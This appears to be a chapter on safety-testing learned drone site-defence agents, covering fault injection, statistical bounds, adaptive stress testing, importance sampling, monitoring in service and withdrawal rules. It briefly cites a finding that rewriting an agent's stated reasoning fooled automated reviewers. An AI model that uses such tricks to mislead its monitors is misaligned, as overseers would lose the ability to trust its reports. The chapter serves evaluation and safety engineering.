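Testers can cause faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication failures among AI agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Testers can also repeat the faults they inject. *BT-Agent* (2026) compares runs of a robot agent with and without faults, using the same tasks and settings.

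Some faults in *BT-Agent* are obvious to the robot, such as a reported blockage on its route. Others are silent, such as a false report that it has arrived when it has stopped short, or a jump in its estimated position without warning. Silent faults matter more here, because the Gettysburg's crew relied on IFF equipment that they wrongly believed was working. Tests should therefore include a data link that shows "connected" while it delivers positions half a minute old.

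The table gives a test plan for the site-defence agents. Its figures are examples.

| Condition and cause tested | Fault injected | Harm measured | Result that fails the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Teammates and bystanders hit, and near misses | Hits above either budget |
| Identification replies missing or late (degraded sensing) | Friendly drones answer 60% of queries instead of 95%, or answer ten seconds late | Silent friendly drones netted | Hits above the teammate budget |
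| Dropped data link (lost shared picture) | One agent loses contact for 20 minutes while friendly drones take off | Hits and launches by that agent | Any launch after its permission has expired |
| Friends returning in a group (misidentification, spillover) | Ten friendly drones return together with an intruder among them | Friendly drones hit by nets meant for the intruder | Any launch with a friendly drone within 70 metres of the target |
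| Changed task (rule gap) | The supervisor closes half the airspace to nets during the episode | Launches into the closed half | Any such launch after the order arrives |
| Unlisted bystander (misidentification, rule gap) | A paraglider, absent from training, crosses the site | Launches at or near the paraglider | Any launch that could reach the paraglider |
| Shorter decision time (time pressure) | Contacts first appear 400 metres away instead of 2,000 | Wrongful hits, and launches without a second look | Hits above either budget |
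| Pairs of these | Two faults at once, such as missing replies while a group returns | Everything in both rows | Any result that fails either row |

The budgets stay the same when something goes wrong. An intruder at 400 metres leaves the agents ten seconds instead of 90 to look before they must launch. The agents will probably let more intruders through, which is acceptable up to a separate limit that the designer sets, but they should not hit more friends.

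The test plan should include pairs of faults because real incidents usually combine several causes. For example, faulty replies are much more dangerous when most contacts are returning friends. The normal case, the six single faults and the 15 possible pairs make 22 conditions to test.

Each row also needs a variety of faults. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) describes a fault by who fails, how and how often, and its hardest tests use different faults from those in training. If receivers in training always failed completely, the test should include one that misses every third reply. Random error sizes may not be enough. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) warns that cars trained with them may cope with frequent minor faults but not with critical ones, so it trains a second agent to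 choose the most disruptive errors.

The tester should also remove an agent halfway through some episodes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), drones that had trained in teams of different sizes kept collecting data well after losing members, even though they hadn't practised such losses. The study doesn't show whether a smaller team does more harm.

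### How many clean episodes are enough

Some harms should almost never happen, such as netting a drone that has just identified itself as friendly or dropping wreckage on a person. A good test will probably contain none of them, so the tester has to work out how much their absence proves about the agent's safety.

If the probability of harm is $p$ in each episode, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

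$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the exact form for small medical trials, and the approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30. A thousand clean episodes therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean episodes in each condition, or 660,000 for all 22. At ten seconds of computing per episode, that takes 76 days on one computer and less than a day on a hundred.

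A rule that allows no hits will reject many good agents. If the true rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the permitted rate, the agents have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 episodes without a hit. A test that allows two hits in 63,000 episodes gives the same upper limit of 1 in 10,000, and the same agents would pass it about 65% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of episodes and the number of hits allowed before starting, since otherwise they might be tempted to stop when the results happen to look good.

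Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a designer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The version that goes into service should therefore pass a final test on new episodes.

The formula also requires independent trials. If a dead receiver makes all 30 friendly drones in an episode fall silent, that counts as one trial of how the agents handle a dead receiver, not 30.

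A count of zero is also worthless if the test couldn't have detected the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. The US Army's mock battles could miss friendly fire because, the Office of Technology Assessment notes, the lasers that recorded hits might not penetrate dust, and friendly fire was more likely in dusty conditions. Likewise, a simulator that doesn't model falling wreckage will never record the injuries it would cause on the ground.

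### Why an average hides the dangerous condition

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 episodes in each of the 22 conditions. The agents hit a friendly drone in 50 of the episodes that combine missing replies with a returning group, and in none of the others. The risk is 5% when that combination occurs, but the average across all conditions is 50 in 22,000, or 0.23%, which would meet a limit of 0.3%.

Weighting each condition by how often it occurs would hide the problem even more. If the combination came up in one real episode in 1,000, it would add only 0.005% to the average. The weighted average helps predict losses over a year, but an opponent who can jam the replies can cause the combination at will, so the agents should have to pass in every condition separately.

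### How to search for rare failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the humanoid had trained for. When 50 versions of the humanoid were tested at random, 36 never fell, so a tester could not tell which of those 36 was safest.

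Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to look for failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when they are in danger of colliding. It works in four steps:

1. The tester defines the failure, in this case two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.
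2. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, in this case what the pilots do when they have no instruction to follow. A model based on radar data gives the probability of each choice.
3. The simulator plays out the encounter and gives the algorithm a reward.
4. The algorithm repeats this up to 2,000 times, increasingly trying choices that have led to high rewards, and reports the best sequence it has found.

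The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in the failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without the failure}\\ \log p(x) & \text{for each disturbance } x \text{ on the way}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, and $p(x)$ is the probability of the disturbance. The distance tells the algorithm when it is getting close. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the algorithm looks for the likeliest route to a failure. In the site-defence example, a friendly drone misses a query with probability 0.05 and the camera mislabels it with probability 0.1. A wrongful hit that needs one of each has a probability of 1 in 200, while one that needs four missed replies has a probability of 1 in 160,000. The search would favour the first.

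Lee and colleagues found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 among three. The algorithm chose the manoeuvres, so these are not accident rates. Few of the near collisions had a single cause, which is another reason to test pairs of faults. Some of the three-aircraft failures could not have happened with two. In these, the aircraft coordinated in pairs, their messages conflicted, and all three pilots received the same instruction. Site-defence agents should therefore be tested at full team size, even if smaller teams take less computing to simulate.

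The method also works on mature commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planning software by adding errors to its estimate of where a car was as the car cut in front. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of 300 episodes, but its failures tended to follow one pattern. Another method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused nine collisions in 300 episodes, but these were more varied and involved errors that were more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car. Testers of a learned agent also need to separate avoidable harms from unavoidable ones, because better decisions by the agent can prevent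 only the avoidable ones.

Adaptive stress testing shows how a failure can happen but not how often. Importance sampling estimates the frequency, using the same reweighting that lets designers stage rare faults more often in training:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the starting condition of episode $t$, $p$ is its real probability, $q$ is its probability in the test, and $C_t$ is 1 if the agents do harm and 0 otherwise. Suppose a receiver fails in 1 in 1,000 real episodes, and the agents then hit a friendly drone 20% of the time. The true rate of hits is 1 in 5,000, and 1,000 random episodes would include no hits 82% of the time. If the tester makes the receiver fail in half of the 1,000 episodes, there will be about 100 hits. Each hit has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the weights add up to 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2/1,000, or 1 in 5,000.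 Random testing would need about 500,000 episodes to produce as many hits.

The tester still has to know which conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues learned this from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They trained a network to predict failures from the starting conditions, then concentrated the tests on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The method works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors. For example, if early site-defence agents net everything in sight but the finished agent fails only when two tracks cross, the early failures would help little in predicting the later ones.

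### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues point out that if adaptive stress testing finds no failure, there may be none, or the algorithm may have missed it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field where the method began, concludes that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability can guarantee safety, because they may not cover every scenario.

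*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how importance sampling can also mislead when the test conditions under-represent some of the failures. Suppose that crossed tracks also cause a wrongful hit in one real episode in 1,000, but the tester concentrates on receivers and stages crossed tracks in only one test episode in 100,000. A test of 1,000 episodes will miss them 99% of the time and estimate a rate of 1 in 5,000, a sixth of the true rate. If they do turn up once, that hit has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, more than 80 times the true rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calculates how far such estimates can be wrong after a limited number of samples, but no calculation can account for situations the simulator never produces.

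If a search finds no failures, the tester can check the search itself by planting one. The tester could secretly alter the agents so that they ignore friendly replies in one corner of the site, and then run the same search. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

### Unfamiliar teammates and opponents

Agents should also face teammates and opponents they never met in training. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents trained by self-play can adapt too closely to particular opponents. It uses a league of varied opponents to prevent this, but the people who design the agents usually choose the league too. A separate group should supply the opponents for the final test, including some trained to provoke wrongful hits.

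Teammates need the same treatment, because unfamiliar teammates weakened the strongest team in Hawili and colleagues' benchmark. For the site-defence agents, unfamiliar teammates could include human pilots, older drones that report their positions less often, and agents trained by another method.

The number of strangers matters more than the number of episodes with each. If the agents work safely with 20 strangers chosen at random, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%, on the share of future partners with whom they would be unsafe. They could therefore still be unsafe with one partner in seven, even if they have flown thousands of episodes with each of the 20. The tester should report both the average result and the worst result with any partner.

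### Measure restraint and usefulness together

Agents that never launch would pass every row of the test table, so the tester must also measure how useful they are. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) sorts the agents in a simulated New York into four groups, by whether they reached their destination and whether they stayed away from unsafe places. Sorting the site-defence agents' episodes in the same way shows more than two separate percentages. Suppose two teams each stop the intruders in 80% of episodes and avoid harm in 80%. The first team does both in 80% and neither in 20%, which suggests a single fault that causes both failures, such as a dead receiver. The second does both in only 60%. In 20% it stops the intruders but harms someone, and in the other 20% it harms nobody but lets intruders through. That team seems to be trading one aim against the other, so its decision threshold or training may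 need work.

Four more measures help to explain such results:

- **Harms per opportunity**: friendly drones hit, divided by friendly drones that came within range. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts the strikes that language models order on purely civilian targets in each simulation. Such a count also depends on how many civilian targets a scenario contains.
- **Near misses**: nets that pass within 10 metres of a friendly or neutral drone, and launches that someone stopped in time.
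- **Blocked actions**: launches that the shield prevented. If there are many, the agents may be safe only because of the shield.
- **Tasks abandoned**: intruders that the agents stopped following although they still had time to identify them.

A near miss can also show what prevented the harm. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an American tank unit in the Gulf War that had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, heading the same way. A gunner noticed that their wheels looked hot on the thermal imager, like those of American infantry vehicles, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to American scouts who, according to radio reports, were behind the unit. Designers who record such cases learn which cues to give an agent.

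Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) show the need for separate measures most clearly in *REBAR*, a test framework funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. They tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment in 215 scenarios of varying difficulty. The drone was good at recognising bystanders and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy scenarios. They concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely. Better recognition would probably not have helped, because the drone already recognised the bystanders. The framework can check this by replacing the camera's output with perfect identifications.

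Its scoring also shows how a summary can mislead. The score for a run is the difficulty of the easiest test that the drone passed, so failing an easy test can raise the score and make the drone seem to have improved. In the researchers' example, one such failure raises the score from 30 to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100% to about 67%.

### Simulation and field trials

A simulator can run hundreds of thousands of episodes, but its results depend on what its designers put in. Diller and colleagues say theirs cannot measure whether a hardware kill switch works reliably or how well the drone resists physical tampering. For the site-defence agents, a field trial would also show whether a hold-fire order reaches an agent behind a building and how far the wind carries a net.

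Field trials are too small to prove that a harm is rare. At 20 episodes a day, running 30,000 episodes would take more than four years. Field trials are most useful for checking the simulator. If friendly drones answer 80% of queries in the field instead of the simulator's 95%, the tester should correct the simulator and repeat the simulated tests.

The largest published field measurements of friendly fire concern people. In 83 mock battles at the Army's National Training Center, friendly direct fire caused at least 1% of the visiting units' vehicle losses. The Office of Technology Assessment gives two reasons why this share was so much lower than in the Gulf War. Dust may have hidden some cases, and the skilled resident opposing force inflicted such heavy losses that the friendly share looked small. The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Of all artillery missions,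 3.6% hit the unit's own side, but among the roughly one-third that hit anything, the share was about a tenth.

Field trials of identification aids have been much smaller. Kogler's live-fire exercises, for example, had twelve participants. None of these trials counted the teammates and bystanders hit by a learned agent in the field. A trial that did could include occasional stray friendly vehicles, which the Army began adding to its exercises after the Gulf War so that soldiers could practise not shooting.

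### Watch for conditions that nobody tested

Test results apply only while conditions resemble those of the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and concludes that some of the evidence can come only from monitoring in service. It covers AI agents that keep a memory and choose their own tools, so their behaviour can change even when nobody updates them. The site-defence agents have a fixed policy, but a new drone model or a foggy winter could still make their test results outdated.

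Richard and colleagues suggest running the system many times on the same task, with everything else fixed, to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. Operators can then monitor the system in service by comparing its behaviour with this baseline. Richard and colleagues also warn that a good overall success rate can hide severe instability in particular situations.

The table lists some signs that the site-defence operators could watch.

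| Sign | Tested range | Response outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Missing replies from drones known to be friendly | Up to 3 in 20 | Stop treating silence as evidence of an intruder |
| Contacts labelled "unknown" | Up to 5 in 100 | Require a supervisor's approval for each launch |
| Friendly drones in the air at once | Up to 10 | Close the return routes to nets |
| Launches blocked by the shield | Up to 2 per episode | Check whether opponents are hiding near friendly drones |

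The first limit is four missing replies out of 20 queries. If known friends answer 95% of queries, four or more replies will be missing only 1.6% of the time, so false alarms are rare. If a fault has cut the reply rate to 60%, four or more will be missing 98% of the time. The agents can therefore detect almost every such fault by sending 20 queries to drones on the launch pad before any intruder appears.

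Operators have to count harm itself, because the number of intruders stopped is not enough to warn them of it. The attacks in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* raised the harm without lowering the reward. Harm is harder to count in service than in a simulator because nobody knows the true identity of every contact. Operators should recover every netted drone and account for every friendly drone that fails to return. Otherwise, they may record a wrongful hit as a success.

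For each launch, the log should contain the sensor data, the estimated probabilities, the messages received, the shield's decision and the software version. Investigators can then replay the episode with one change, such as a restored reply, to see whether the agents would still have launched. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay reproduces only what the log captured. They also cite evidence that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised automated reviewers' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Investigators should therefore start their review of the log with what the agents did.

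### Decide in advance when to withdraw the agents

Operators should set the criteria for withdrawal before the agents enter service, because after an incident there will be pressure to explain it away. They should withdraw the agents if they net even one drone they could have recognised as friendly, since the constraint bans such hits absolutely. For other mistakes, operators should set a limit on the number of hits. If the agents really average 0.01 teammate hits per episode, there is an 18% chance of at least one hit in the first 20 episodes, so a single hit is weak evidence that the tests were wrong. The chance of two or more is less than 2%, so two hits would be a good reason to withdraw the agents and investigate.

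Test results should also expire. Richard and colleagues recommend defining the conditions under which evidence lapses and making someone responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For the site-defence agents, the results could lapse after a year, or sooner if the software, the sensors or the friendly drones change.

A software update needs new tests even if it makes the agents safer on average. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and rewarded the search for finding near collisions that only ACAS X failed to prevent. ACAS X was safer overall, but the search found such cases in 10 of 2,700 encounters. The developers could examine each case and judge whether it was likely enough to matter.

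Withdrawing the agents leaves the site open to intruders, so the operators also need a fallback, such as a crew that regularly practises launching nets by hand. Without one, they may keep using agents they no longer trust.
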